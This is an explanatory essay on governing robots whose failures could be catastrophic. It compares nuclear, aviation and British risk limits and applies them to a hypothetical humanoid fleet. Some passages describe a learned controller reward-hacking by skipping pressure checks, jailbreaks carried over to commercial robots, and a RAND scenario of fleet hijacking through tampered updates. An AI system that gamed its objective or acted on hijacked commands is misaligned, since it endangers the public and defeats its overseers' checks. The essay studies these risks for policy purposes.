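# Governing robots whose failures could be catastrophic

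## Which robots could cause a catastrophe, and who oversees them now

A robot is a machine that moves or handles things with some independence from the people around it. Robots weld car bodies, carry shelves through warehouses, help surgeons operate and drive taxis. Several companies now sell humanoids, which have a head, arms and legs and can in principle do many different jobs. Most robot failures hurt nobody, and occasionally one hurts a single person. A few kinds of robot could do far more harm because of what they handle, how much energy they carry or how many of them run the same software. Governing such robots means deciding whether and where they may operate, and on what evidence. The nuclear, aviation and chemical industries have long experience with decisions like these, but robotics has little.

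### Terms

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which maintains the field's vocabulary, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, manipulates objects or positions them (ISO, 2021). The control system counts as part of the robot, so the definition covers software as well as motors. It is broad enough to include both self-driving cars and drones that pick their own routes, although different authorities oversee each.

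Engineers used to write robots' control rules by hand, but more and more robots now have a learned controller, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest type, the vision-language-action model. It turns camera images and an instruction into movements, using the same next-token prediction that produces a chatbot's replies. An engineer can look up the hand-written rule that opens a gripper, but a learned controller has no such rule, and its makers find out how it will behave in an unfamiliar room mostly by testing it there.

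A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as chlorine in a tank. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, defines both terms in nearly the same way. However, it defines risk as the probability and degree of "an injury or damage to health", which suggests a single victim. Another article requires the European Commission to also consider how many people a type of machine could hurt, and whether they would recover, before adding that type to the list for special checks.

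A catastrophic failure is one that kills many people, does damage on a comparable scale, or does damage that cannot be undone. The number of people a single failure could kill matters, and average yearly deaths don't show it. A robot that kills one person every year and a robot with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of killing a thousand people both cause one death a year on average, but few regulators would treat them alike.

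In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, a law on the largest AI models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the law defines a "catastrophic risk" as one involving more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack, an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, or a model's escape from control. The figure of 50 is a useful yardstick for robot failures too, although a robot that emptied a tank of chlorine over a town by mistake might well fall outside the law's list of incidents.

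A fleet means all the robots that share one maker's software, servers or operators and can therefore fail together, regardless of who owns them. Ten thousand robots in ten thousand households are one fleet if the same company updates them.

### Five sources of catastrophic potential

Some robots are dangerous because of the material they handle. Laboratory robots measure out reagents, mix them and run the reaction with little supervision. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, give the example of a lab automation system that synthesises a hazardous compound and releases it, accidentally or deliberately. Such a robot may be too weak to injure anyone by force, but if it released a pathogen or nuclear material, the harm could keep spreading long after the robot was switched off.

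A driverless freight train could cause a catastrophe even without toxic cargo. A 10,000-tonne train moving at 20 metres a second has 2 billion joules of kinetic energy (half its mass times its speed squared), roughly the energy in half a tonne of TNT. Energy and mass are the oldest source of machine accidents and the easiest to read off a specification sheet.

An armed drone is built to kill, so attacking the wrong target can be deadly even if nothing else goes wrong. Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI-controlled drones meant to kill were already in service, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat.

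Robotaxis can be fairly safe individually and still pose a larger danger as a fleet, because many can fail together. A worn brake endangers one car, but a faulty software release reaches every car in the fleet. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several machines or safeguards at once. Robotaxis from a single operator have already stalled in the street together. Inspecting one machine, however carefully, doesn't show how many others would fail at the same time. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about AI models in general, under the name monoculture: where one or a few models dominate, a subtle flaw in them turns up everywhere.

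The ability to reproduce is the only one of these abilities that no robot on the market has. The closest existing machines are factory arms that help assemble other arms, but people order the parts and run the line. If a robot could copy itself and the number of copies doubled every month, there would be more than a thousand robots after ten months, and the manufacturer would have no list of them to use in a recall. Perlo and colleagues ask whether the law should let robots build other robots, but leave the question open.

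These sources can combine, as in an invented example of 100,000 humanoids running one software release. Each works 4,000 hours a year, about twice as many as a full-time employee, for a total of 400 million robot-hours. None carries a weapon or can copy itself, and a 70-kilogram humanoid at walking pace has about 80 joules of kinetic energy, far less than the train. But 500 of them work next to tanks and valves in chemical plants, running the same software as the other 99,500. The plants account for only 2 million hours, or 0.5% of the total, so nearly everything the maker learns from operating the fleet comes from other settings.

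The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists specialised industrial and healthcare work as promising roles for humanoid robots. The Chinese company Galbot already has humanoids in retail, warehouse and pharmaceutical operations, according to MLex (2026).

### Accident, hijacking and the wrong aim

Suppose one of the 500 robots opens a valve that should have stayed shut, releasing a cloud of gas. At least three different causes could produce the same cloud. The robot may have misread a label in bad light, which is an accident. Someone may have broken into the maker's servers and sent the command, which is a hijacking. Or the controller may have learned the wrong aim, because inspection rounds that finished early scored higher in training and skipping the pressure check saves time.

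Alt and colleagues also distinguish between accidents, misuse and misalignment, in which an AI system's aims differ from the ones its makers intended. Perlo and colleagues class misaligned behaviour as accidental harm. That is defensible, since nobody meant it to happen, but a regulator who treats the two alike will look for the wrong evidence. Enough hours of operation give some idea of how often accidents happen. A controller with the wrong aim, however, is not malfunctioning. It may pass every test that rewards what its training rewarded, and every copy in the fleet has the same aim.

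Hijackers choose when and what to attack, so a lack of past hijackings is poor evidence that none will happen next year. Perlo and colleagues cite experiments in which commercial robots, including four-legged ones, inherited language models' vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on humanoids, includes the possibility that a tampered software pipeline could plant malicious code across a whole fleet unnoticed. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for the RAND Corporation, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) fear that a single software update could give an adversary control of millions of robots, though they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

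### The record so far

Most of the harm robots have done so far has been to one person at a time. The US census of fatal injuries at work records 41 robot-related deaths, fewer than two a year, for the period studied in Layne (2023), *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*. Even if all 41 people had died in one accident, the death toll would have been below California's threshold. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports to the US workplace-safety agency, recommends protecting individual workers with guards and sensors that detect hands and limbs, and with measures to limit finger amputations.

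The counts may be low. Injury records had no standard code for robots, according to *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, a notice from NIOSH, the US institute for research on workplace safety. One incident that Perlo and colleagues cite is a partial exception to the one-victim pattern. In 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse reportedly punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The robot's specification would not have marked it as hazardous, because the harm came from the repellent.

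The risk of a robot catastrophe is mostly inferred from what robots can do and what other technologies have done. A chemical plant killed thousands of people at Bhopal in 1984 with no robot involved, and a robot operating the wrong valve at such a plant might cause similar harm. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario in which participants played a US National Security Council committee. Such exercises test how officials might respond to a robot attack but do not estimate how likely one is.

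The clean record also offers little reassurance, because it comes from a different kind of machine. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) reports that there were 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide in 2024, overwhelmingly conventional ones. There is still little data on robots that run general AI models. Even showcase robots work under narrow conditions. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes a humanoid that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. It ran on a pre-mapped track, in its own lane, with a support crew behind it.

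*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies, most of which concern physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and surviving falls. Fewer deal with cybersecurity or standards, which matter more when a failure affects a whole fleet.

### Who oversees which robots

Oversight goes by sector, and the sector usually follows from what the machine is for.

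| Kind of robot | Who oversees it now | What the rules take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Factory machines | Machinery regulators and workplace-safety agencies | A defined task in a defined space |
| Road vehicles | Vehicle-safety and transport authorities | A road, and a driver or a company in the driver's place |
| Aircraft, including drones | Aviation authorities | Airspace, and usually a responsible pilot |
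| Medical robots | Medical-device regulators | A stated medical use |
| Weapons | Armed forces and defence ministries; international rules on autonomous weapons are still under negotiation | A military chain of command |
| Humanoids | No regulator of their own in the EU, UK or US | Nothing settled |

Current oversight works when someone can state in advance what the machine will do and where. British law, for instance, lets a company take on the legal role of driver for a self-driving car. Perlo and colleagues think this was easier to arrange because car law already had a driver to replace, whereas a robot that looks after someone at home has no such predecessor. General-purpose robots are also hard to classify. The draft of the next edition of ISO's robot vocabulary (ISO, 2025) sorts robots into industrial, service and medical by intended use, and a general-purpose robot has no single intended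 use.

Who oversees a humanoid from the example fleet depends on where it works and what it does. In a warehouse, it is covered by machinery law and the workplace inspector. In a hospital, it is a service robot when it fetches linen, but if it starts lifting patients, the medical-device regulator may take an interest, depending on what the maker says the robot is for. In a chemical plant, the inspectors know tanks and valves, but the robot runs software written mainly for warehouses by a company they do not supervise. If the humanoid drives an ordinary van, it does so without a licence, and the van has no self-driving system for a regulator to approve.

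The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, excludes weapons, most vehicles and aircraft, machines specially designed for military or police purposes, and some household appliances. Most of these have their own laws. The regulation also excludes machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, which could include some of the chemistry robots that handle the most dangerous material.

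Perlo and colleagues reviewed civilian rules in the United States, the EU and the UK and conclude that no adequate certification process exists for robots that move freely between homes, shops and public places. They consider it unrealistic to expect consumer-safety laboratories, which test materials and locks, to evaluate such robots. They also find few reliable benchmarks for robot safety and little clarity about who should monitor robots after sale. Before these gaps can be addressed, someone has to decide which regulator is responsible. After their review, in July 2026, the EU moved the AI Act's high-risk requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation, as a memorandum at the Northern Ireland Assembly explains, but the Commission still has to write the detailed provisions.

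### Whether institutions are falling behind

Liu, who directs research on embodied AI (AI with a physical body) at an institute in Shenzhen, expects robots to spread faster than governments can respond. Liu calls this gap governance lag and divides it into three parts. Observational lag is the time before anyone can reliably see where robots are working and what they do. Institutional lag is the time between a verified signal and a substantive response. Liu counts a new enforceable duty or a formal review as substantive, but not a consultation or a public statement. Distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers and regions that lose out.

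The paper is mainly about labour, which limits its use as evidence about safety. In its worked example, a review of a warehouse might begin once robot-hours rise by more than 20 per cent in a year while human hours in the affected tasks fall by more than 10 per cent. Liu calls these thresholds illustrative. The paper does not measure how long a safety regulator takes to act on a dangerous robot. Liu also concedes that general-purpose systems remain largely in research, pilots or early sales, and that capital costs, safety certification and fitting robots into each site may slow their adoption. Governance lag is therefore a forecast, and it has not been tested for catastrophic failures.

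The observational part of Liu's proposal is the most applicable here. Liu wants large deployers to report the model version, provider, site, kinds of task and operating hours. A safety regulator would need the same facts about the example fleet, at least to learn that 500 of its 100,000 robots are in chemical plants.

Perlo and colleagues write of an "alarming policy vacuum" on the safety of such robots, while Liu describes plenty of law that is fragmented. Liu seems closer to the truth on physical harm, because the table in Perlo and colleagues' own review shows that existing policy at least partly covers accidents and deliberate harm. The risks with no coverage in the table are mostly economic and social.

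AI law may not catch a robot that fits no sector. Goemans and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, explain that rules aimed at AI models assume a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it. But putting the model in a robot changes its abilities with no further training, a change they call embodiment gain. If a model invents a valve number, the error is only a wrong sentence in a chatbot, but it could lead a humanoid to open the wrong valve. SB 53's duties begin with models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and adding a body doesn't raise that count. A smaller model made for robots could fall below the threshold and still run all 100,000 humanoids.

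The argument is plausible but has little support so far. Goemans and colleagues discuss embodiment in one short passage, present it as a limit that may emerge in the coming years, and offer no measurements. They consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what any system built around it can do, so the model would remain the right place to intervene. They accept that rules for models remain necessary but want other rules as well. For robots, that means coordination along the supply chain. In the example fleet, the chain includes at least the model's developer, the humanoid's manufacturer and the chemical plant's operator, and each answers to a different authority, if any.

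## Deciding how much risk to accept

Whichever authority is responsible for a robot has to decide how much risk to accept, because any robot strong or common enough to be useful carries some. Nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry sort activities by the worst harm that could follow, then limit how often that harm may happen. Robot makers have borrowed scales for sorting activities this way, mostly from factories and cars, but have adopted very few of the limits on how often harm may happen.

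### Sorting by worst-case harm

The scales differ most in their top class.

| Scale | What it covers | Top class |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | Laboratory work with microbes | Often fatal infections, usually with no vaccine or treatment |
| US dam hazard classes | Dams | At least one probable death |
| Canadian dam classes | Dams | More than 100 deaths |
| ISO 13849-1 | Safety controls on machinery | Serious injury or death |
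| ISO 26262 | Electronics in road vehicles | Life-threatening or fatal injury |
| IEC 61508 (example scale) | Industrial control systems | Very many deaths |

The machinery and car standards give the same severity grade to a failure that kills one person and a failure that kills a thousand. That made sense for the machines the engineers had in mind, such as presses and welding robots, which injure whoever is standing next to them. The rest of the ISO 13849-1 rating depends on how often that person is near the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. These factors don't help much in rating the risk to people living a mile downwind of a chlorine tank. IEC 61508 distinguishes one death from several, and several from very many, but its scale is only an example in an annex, and users have to decide for themselves how many deaths count as "very many".

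The grade helps determine how reliable a safeguard must be. At the strictest level of ISO 13849-1, a safety function may fail dangerously about once in 10 million to 100 million hours. IEC 61508 has a level ten times stricter. If the maker of the example fleet rates its valve work under ISO 13849-1, the machinery standard, the rating will not prompt anyone to ask for that stricter level.

Older fields don't always separate small disasters from large ones. US federal guidelines put a dam in the high-hazard class if its failure would probably kill even one person, so a dam above a farmhouse shares a class with a dam above a city. Canadian guidelines have separate classes for up to 10 deaths, up to 100, and more than 100. In both countries, the class depends on what lies downstream, so a dam in perfect condition can still be high-hazard. Biosafety levels depend on the organism and the work,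 however good the laboratory's record. By the same logic, a humanoid moving boxes and an identical one working beside a chlorine tank belong in different classes.

The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies by field. The US aviation regulator's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), uses it for any failure that kills two or more people. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example. Anyone who borrows a risk limit from another field should check what kind of event it was set for.

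### One core melt in 10,000 years

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, to explain more clearly what it meant by adequate safety. The NRC's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, traces the seven years of drafts that led to the final statement in 1986.

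The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) policy statement on reactor safety sets two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Accidents killed roughly 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year when the NRC was drafting the policy, so the first objective comes to about 5 in 10 million a year.

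Both figures describe risk to individuals. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective does not depend on how many people an accident affects. A reactor outside a village and one outside a city could meet it equally well. In 1980 the committee had proposed a formula that gave extra weight to large accidents, but the final policy has no such weighting. The formula raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so one accident killing 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths.

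The better-known American figure is one core melt per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, derived it from the goal that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island should happen no more than about once every several decades across all reactors. For the number of reactors it expected, that meant roughly 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, the same figure gives an average of one such accident a century. The NRC adopted the figure on trial in 1983 and left it out of the 1986 statement.

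*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) says US operators must demonstrate that they meet the core-damage figure, but the NRC's own history does not support that. NRC (1998) treats core damage frequency as a subsidiary objective, below the two health objectives. The figure is a guideline, and core damage alone is not a catastrophe. The melted core at Three Mile Island killed nobody, largely because the containment building held. In its 1986 statement, the NRC suggested a much lower figure for large releases of radioactive material, less than one in a million per reactor-year.

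The order of the Forum's reasoning carries over best to robots. The Forum first decided how often the country could tolerate such an accident, then divided that frequency by the number of machines to get a limit for each one. If the number of machines grows a hundredfold and nobody revises the limit for each one, the limit will allow a hundred times as many accidents nationwide.

### Britain's limits and "reasonably practicable"

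Britain's figures for tolerable risk also began with nuclear power. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Sir Frank Layfield recommended in his 1986 report on the Sizewell B reactor inquiry that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extends the approach to other industries.

The framework divides risks into three regions. HSE considers risks in the top region unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. This region begins at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. In the bottom region, below 1 in a million per year for either group, HSE normally asks for little more. Risks in between are tolerable only if the company keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

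The upper limits are loose. According to the safety consultancy Risktec, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it roughly matched the risk in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing, and this limit looks lenient for an oil or petrochemical plant. HSE says the limits seldom affect decisions. In 1999–2000, even construction workers had a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 21,000.

Most decisions therefore depend on ALARP, which requires a company to take a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For everyday hazards, inspectors mainly look for established good practice. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* applies the principle to major chemical sites. There is little established practice for humanoids working among chemical tanks, so their maker would have to argue more from costs and benefits.

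Comparing costs with the expected number of lives saved can make a surprisingly weak case for preventing disasters. Suppose interlocks on the valves would cut the chance of a release that kills 50 people from 1 in 5,000 a year to 1 in 50,000. On average, this would save 0.009 lives a year. In 2001, the benchmark used by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) was £1 million for each death prevented, which makes the interlocks worth £9,000 a year, or £18 for each of the 500 robots. Even if inspectors demanded ten times that, the budget would be £180 per robot a year. HSE does accept higher values for risks that people particularly dread, and a release would also cause costly property damage. Still, this calculation rarely justifies spending much to prevent disasters, which is a good reason to limit their risk separately.

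### Plotting frequency against deaths

HSE derived its separate limit from an FN curve, which shows, for every number N, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. To plot the curve, analysts list the accidents a site could have and estimate how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. A regulator can draw a line across the same chart and object to any part of the curve above it. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested a criterion of this kind for reactors in 1967, measuring accidents by the radioactive iodine they released.

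HSE fixed a single point on the chart. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency at one major industrial site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a decision about a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that the risk would be just tolerable after improvements. The limit is therefore based on one government's judgment about one existing place, and HSE cautions that it may not suit other dangers, such as burst dams.

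Extending a limit for one size of accident to other sizes requires choosing a slope, which is how quickly the acceptable frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. Suppose an accident killing 50 people may happen once in 5,000 years. If ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, an accident killing 500 people may happen once in 50,000 years. If it must be a hundred times rarer, as in Dutch guidelines for chemical sites, the limit is once in 500,000 years. Only the steeper slope treats a rare disaster as worse than many small accidents that cause the same average number of deaths.

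We can't determine mathematically which slope is right. In 1981, according to the NRC's history, two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, proposed two alternative limits for US reactors. For an accident with a frequency of once in 10,000 reactor-years, one limit allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths and the other 0.1.

Robots also make it harder to decide what counts as one activity. HSE assesses all the chemical units that a company controls at one location together, but it also treats a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line carrying dangerous goods, as a single activity. A fleet running a single software release is arguably like the pipeline. However, HSE was thinking of physical places and routes, so a regulator would have to deliberately extend the approach to cover such a fleet.

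### One in a billion flight hours

While certifying Concorde in the 1960s, British aviation regulators set a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each kind of catastrophic system failure. According to FAA guidance, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Systems on the new aircraft should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up the risk of every possible failure to check this proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that no more than 100 kinds of system failure could be catastrophic and divided the total equally among them.

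The allowance for the whole aircraft is therefore a hundred times larger than the figure for each failure condition. That figure is for checking hazards that engineers can treat statistically, and the FAA says it is not an accident-rate goal. Meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, with narrow exceptions for failures that are almost physically implausible. A humanoid robot that could release chlorine because its controller misread one label would have trouble meeting that rule, even if engineers calculated that such a misreading would be very rare.

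The FAA also defines this standard in words: a catastrophic failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. A type of airliner can meet both the numerical limit and this definition. A very large fleet could meet the numerical limit and still be expected to have a catastrophic failure during its operating life, because the example fleet passes a billion hours in two and a half years.

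### Tests without numbers

Most rules for robots describe acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. US vehicle-safety law aims to protect the public from "unreasonable risk" of accidents. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more specific, requiring the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall.

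Such tests have advantages. Judges and juries can apply them, the standards can rise as technology improves, and nobody has to state a failure rate more precisely than the evidence allows. For cars, there is also plenty of data for the comparison with a human, since people drive enormous distances every year and police record the crashes.

Standards that compare a robot with a careful and competent human work less well for catastrophes, because they consider one driver in one car. A whole fleet of robotaxis could misread the same road sign in the same minute, which ten thousand careful and competent drivers would not do. The natural comparison for the 500 humanoids in chemical plants is a careful and competent plant operator, which also leaves out the risk that many robots fail at once.

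The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles come closer to setting a target, suggesting one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion. For the example fleet, which operates 400 million hours a year, that would mean 40 deaths a year. The criterion does not distinguish between 40 deaths in separate accidents and 40 deaths in a single accident.

### The example fleet

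Suppose a regulator adopted aviation's limit and allowed the example fleet one catastrophic failure per billion robot-hours, from all causes together. The fleet works 400 million hours a year, so the limit would allow an average of 0.4 catastrophes a year, or one every two and a half years. Aviation applies its limit to each kind of failure separately. If the regulator did the same for 100 kinds of failure, the limit would allow an average of 40 catastrophes a year.

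It makes more sense to work backwards, as the Atomic Industrial Forum did. The regulator picks a tolerable frequency of catastrophe for the whole fleet, say one in 10,000 years, and divides it by the number of robot-hours in a year to get a limit per robot-hour. That limit depends heavily on which robots could cause a catastrophe.

| Robots that could cause it | Robot-hours a year | Events a year at one in a billion per hour | Rate that gives one event in 10,000 years |
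|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 400 million | 0.4 | 2.5 in 10 trillion per hour |
| Only the 500 in chemical plants | 2 million | 0.002 | 5 in 100 billion per hour |

The target is 4,000 times stricter than one in a billion if any robot in the fleet could cause a catastrophe, and 20 times stricter if only the 500 could. A maker who can show that the other 99,500 robots could not cause one gets a target 200 times less strict, which is probably more than it could gain by improving the controller. But this is itself a safety claim, and it depends on keeping those robots away from places where they could do such damage. Showing that a robot meets either target is a separate and harder problem.

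The NRC also uses one in 10,000 years as a guideline for nuclear power, but applies it to each reactor. Suppose the 500 robots work in ten plants, 50 in each, and the regulator allows one catastrophe per plant every 10,000 years. The fleet may then have one every 1,000 years, and each robot may have a 5 in 10 billion chance per hour of causing one, ten times the figure in the table. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people is looser still. A plant with 50 robots would stay within it if each robot had a one in a billion chance per hour of causing such an accident, provided that the plant's tanks, pipes and human staff added no risk of one.

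The unit of a risk limit can matter as much as the number. A yearly limit on the whole fleet seems the better starting point for robots, because a limit per robot-hour allows more catastrophes as the maker sells more robots. If the fleet doubles, the permitted rate per robot-hour should halve. A national regulator would also have to divide a total limit among fleets, since five fleets each limited to one catastrophe in 10,000 years could together produce one every 2,000 years.

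An average rate also doesn't show whether catastrophes happen separately or together. An average of 0.4 a year could mean one every two and a half years. It could also mean that a faulty update causes ten on the same afternoon every 25 years, which would be too many for emergency services to handle at once.

### Objections to numerical targets

Critics complain that such numbers look far more exact than they are. Aviation's figure of 100 kinds of failure was a convenient assumption. In *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, Vincent (2021) starts from an accident rate of four per million hours instead of one and still arrives at one in a billion. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues object to the way industry uses targets of the British kind. The NRC's advisory committee admitted in 1987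 that risk analysts have a "fundamental inability" to calculate precise values.

The committee answered that regulators and industry would still make more consistent decisions with goals and risk analysis than without them, as long as they left generous margins. This argument is convincing when they use the numbers to compare options. For example, keeping most of the fleet away from chlorine would still be worthwhile even if the estimated failure rate of a humanoid were wrong by a factor of ten. The argument is less convincing when a company uses a calculated rate as a pass mark. The FAA can defend its figures by pointing to decades of acceptable safety in service, but robots with learned controllers have no comparable record.

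Unknown failure modes are harder to account for, because analysts can only add up the risks of failures they have thought of. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals, saying there was no basis for measuring the risk. Analysts have the same trouble measuring the risks from hijacked software updates and from controllers that have learned the wrong goal, and either risk could easily be larger than everything in the calculation combined.

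The most useful reply comes from the advisory committee's 1980 proposal. The committee wanted to limit both how often a core might melt and the chance of a large release if one did. One reason for the second limit was that sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures made it hard to show with confidence that melts were much rarer than 1 in 10,000 a year. In 1987 the committee suggested keeping the chance of a large release after a melt below one in ten.

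A regulator could treat the chemical plants the same way. It would assume that a robot has opened the valve, for whatever reason, and require that dangerous amounts of gas reach the town in fewer than one in ten such cases. Nobody would then have to estimate how often robots go wrong. The method fails if someone who hijacks the robot can also switch off the gas detectors, so the remaining barriers have to be out of a hijacker's reach.

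Strict targets also have drawbacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), written for the British government, names risk aversion as one of three regulatory causes of high cost and delay in nuclear projects. Robots could save lives by replacing people in dangerous workplaces, and a regulator who keeps the robots out gives up that benefit.

The example fleet's 500 plant robots work as many hours as 1,000 full-time employees. If those employees faced the risk that British construction workers did in 1999–2000, replacing them would save one life about every 21 years. At one catastrophe per billion robot-hours, the plants would have one every 500 years. If each catastrophe killed 50 people, they would cause an average of one death every ten years, about twice as many as the robots prevent. At one catastrophe in 10,000 years, the average falls to one death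 every 200 years, far fewer than the robots prevent. These rough figures omit releases that human workers would have caused; including them would favour the robots further. Even so, the benefits do not justify simply adopting aviation's number.

Averages like these also don't show who bears the risk. The 50 people who might die live near the plants, while most of the savings go to the plants' owners, the robots' maker and customers elsewhere. HSE's limits on individual risk partly address this, since they protect each neighbour however large the total benefit, and they are ten times stricter for the public than for workers. But people may still reject a risk that falls within the limits. Britain began licensing adventure centres after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, although the historical risk of death was low. HSE presents this as a case in which public concern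 outweighed the figures.

If the choice is partly political, regulators may be the wrong people to make it. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce argued that the government should define tolerable risk for the whole country. In March 2026 ministers told the UK Parliament that an independent panel would review how the nuclear sector interprets HSE's framework. The panel was due to report by June, and the government also promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

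The NRC is reconsidering a similar principle. In July 2026 it proposed to stop requiring operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", while leaving the dose limits unchanged (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The proposal concerns exposure to radiation, not the risk of accidents, but robot regulators will also have to decide whether a company that has met the limit must keep making its machines safer.

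## Deciding what to prohibit and where to keep robots out

A regulator can prohibit some kinds of robots and keep others away from places where a failure could kill many people, so it doesn't need a failure rate for every robot. In the example fleet, the maker's target is 200 times less strict if the 99,500 robots outside chemical plants cannot cause a catastrophe. That requires limits on where those robots can go or what they can do. It is hard to find limits that still hold after someone hijacks the robots.

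### Hijacking at scale

Vermeer and colleagues make the fullest argument for such limits in their RAND paper. They worry about agile, dexterous robots being combined with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. An attacker with AGI could find a flaw that many robots share, take them all over and leave them to improvise. A lone criminal might use one hijacked robot to stalk or assault someone with little risk of arrest. A hostile state could use other people's robots to wage something close to an insurgency.

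Their most detailed scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks in the area. Other vehicles block the highways to keep fire engines out, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work close enough to be at risk from blast, fire or fumes, and the country loses the use of a third of its container-shipping capacity. Repairs are slow because robots have replaced many of the people who knew how to do the work, and nobody trusts the robots any more.

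The scenario comes with no estimate of its likelihood. Parts of it don't need AGI, since researchers have already hijacked commercial robots over Bluetooth, according to the security company Recorded Future (2026). But the attackers would need a great deal of explosive, which is hard to get. The scenario is most useful for showing that the dangerous robots don't have to work at the tanks. They arrive from warehouses, streets and building sites, so a rule that covered only the 500 humanoids in chemical plants would miss them.

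### Restricting by ability and by place

Vermeer and colleagues arrange the possible safeguards as a pyramid. Safe design forms the base. It means reliable software, a body that can work near people, and somewhere for the robot to go when it breaks down. Security against hackers and physical tampering comes next. Law is at the top and includes liability, compulsory standards and, for the riskiest uses, bans.

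How strict the law should be depends on both the robot and the place. A robot that can only vacuum floors needs few rules in a home or an office and more on a military base, and it should not enter a command centre or the Oval Office. A robot with legs, hands and enough onboard computing to run an AGI model would face tighter rules everywhere. Only a few combinations would be illegal in every civilian setting, the clearest being a generally capable, AGI-controlled robot with weapons. The paper also suggests banning fully automated operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, unless the benefits justify the extreme risk.

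For everything else, it proposes a cybersecurity principle called least functionality, which means giving a system only the abilities its job requires. A robot that never has to pick anything up should have no hands. Even a skilled hacker can do much less damage with a Roomba than with a humanoid.

Least functionality works well for hardware and less well for learned controllers. Suppose the regulator tells the maker of the example fleet to remove valve-turning from the 99,500 robots that don't need it. A learned controller may have picked up the movement from opening jars and taps, so there may be no separate routine to delete. The maker could train the robot to refuse when it sees an industrial valve, but a hijacker could reverse that training. The principle also conflicts with the reason people buy humanoids, since they want one machine that can do many jobs.

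### Nine proposals

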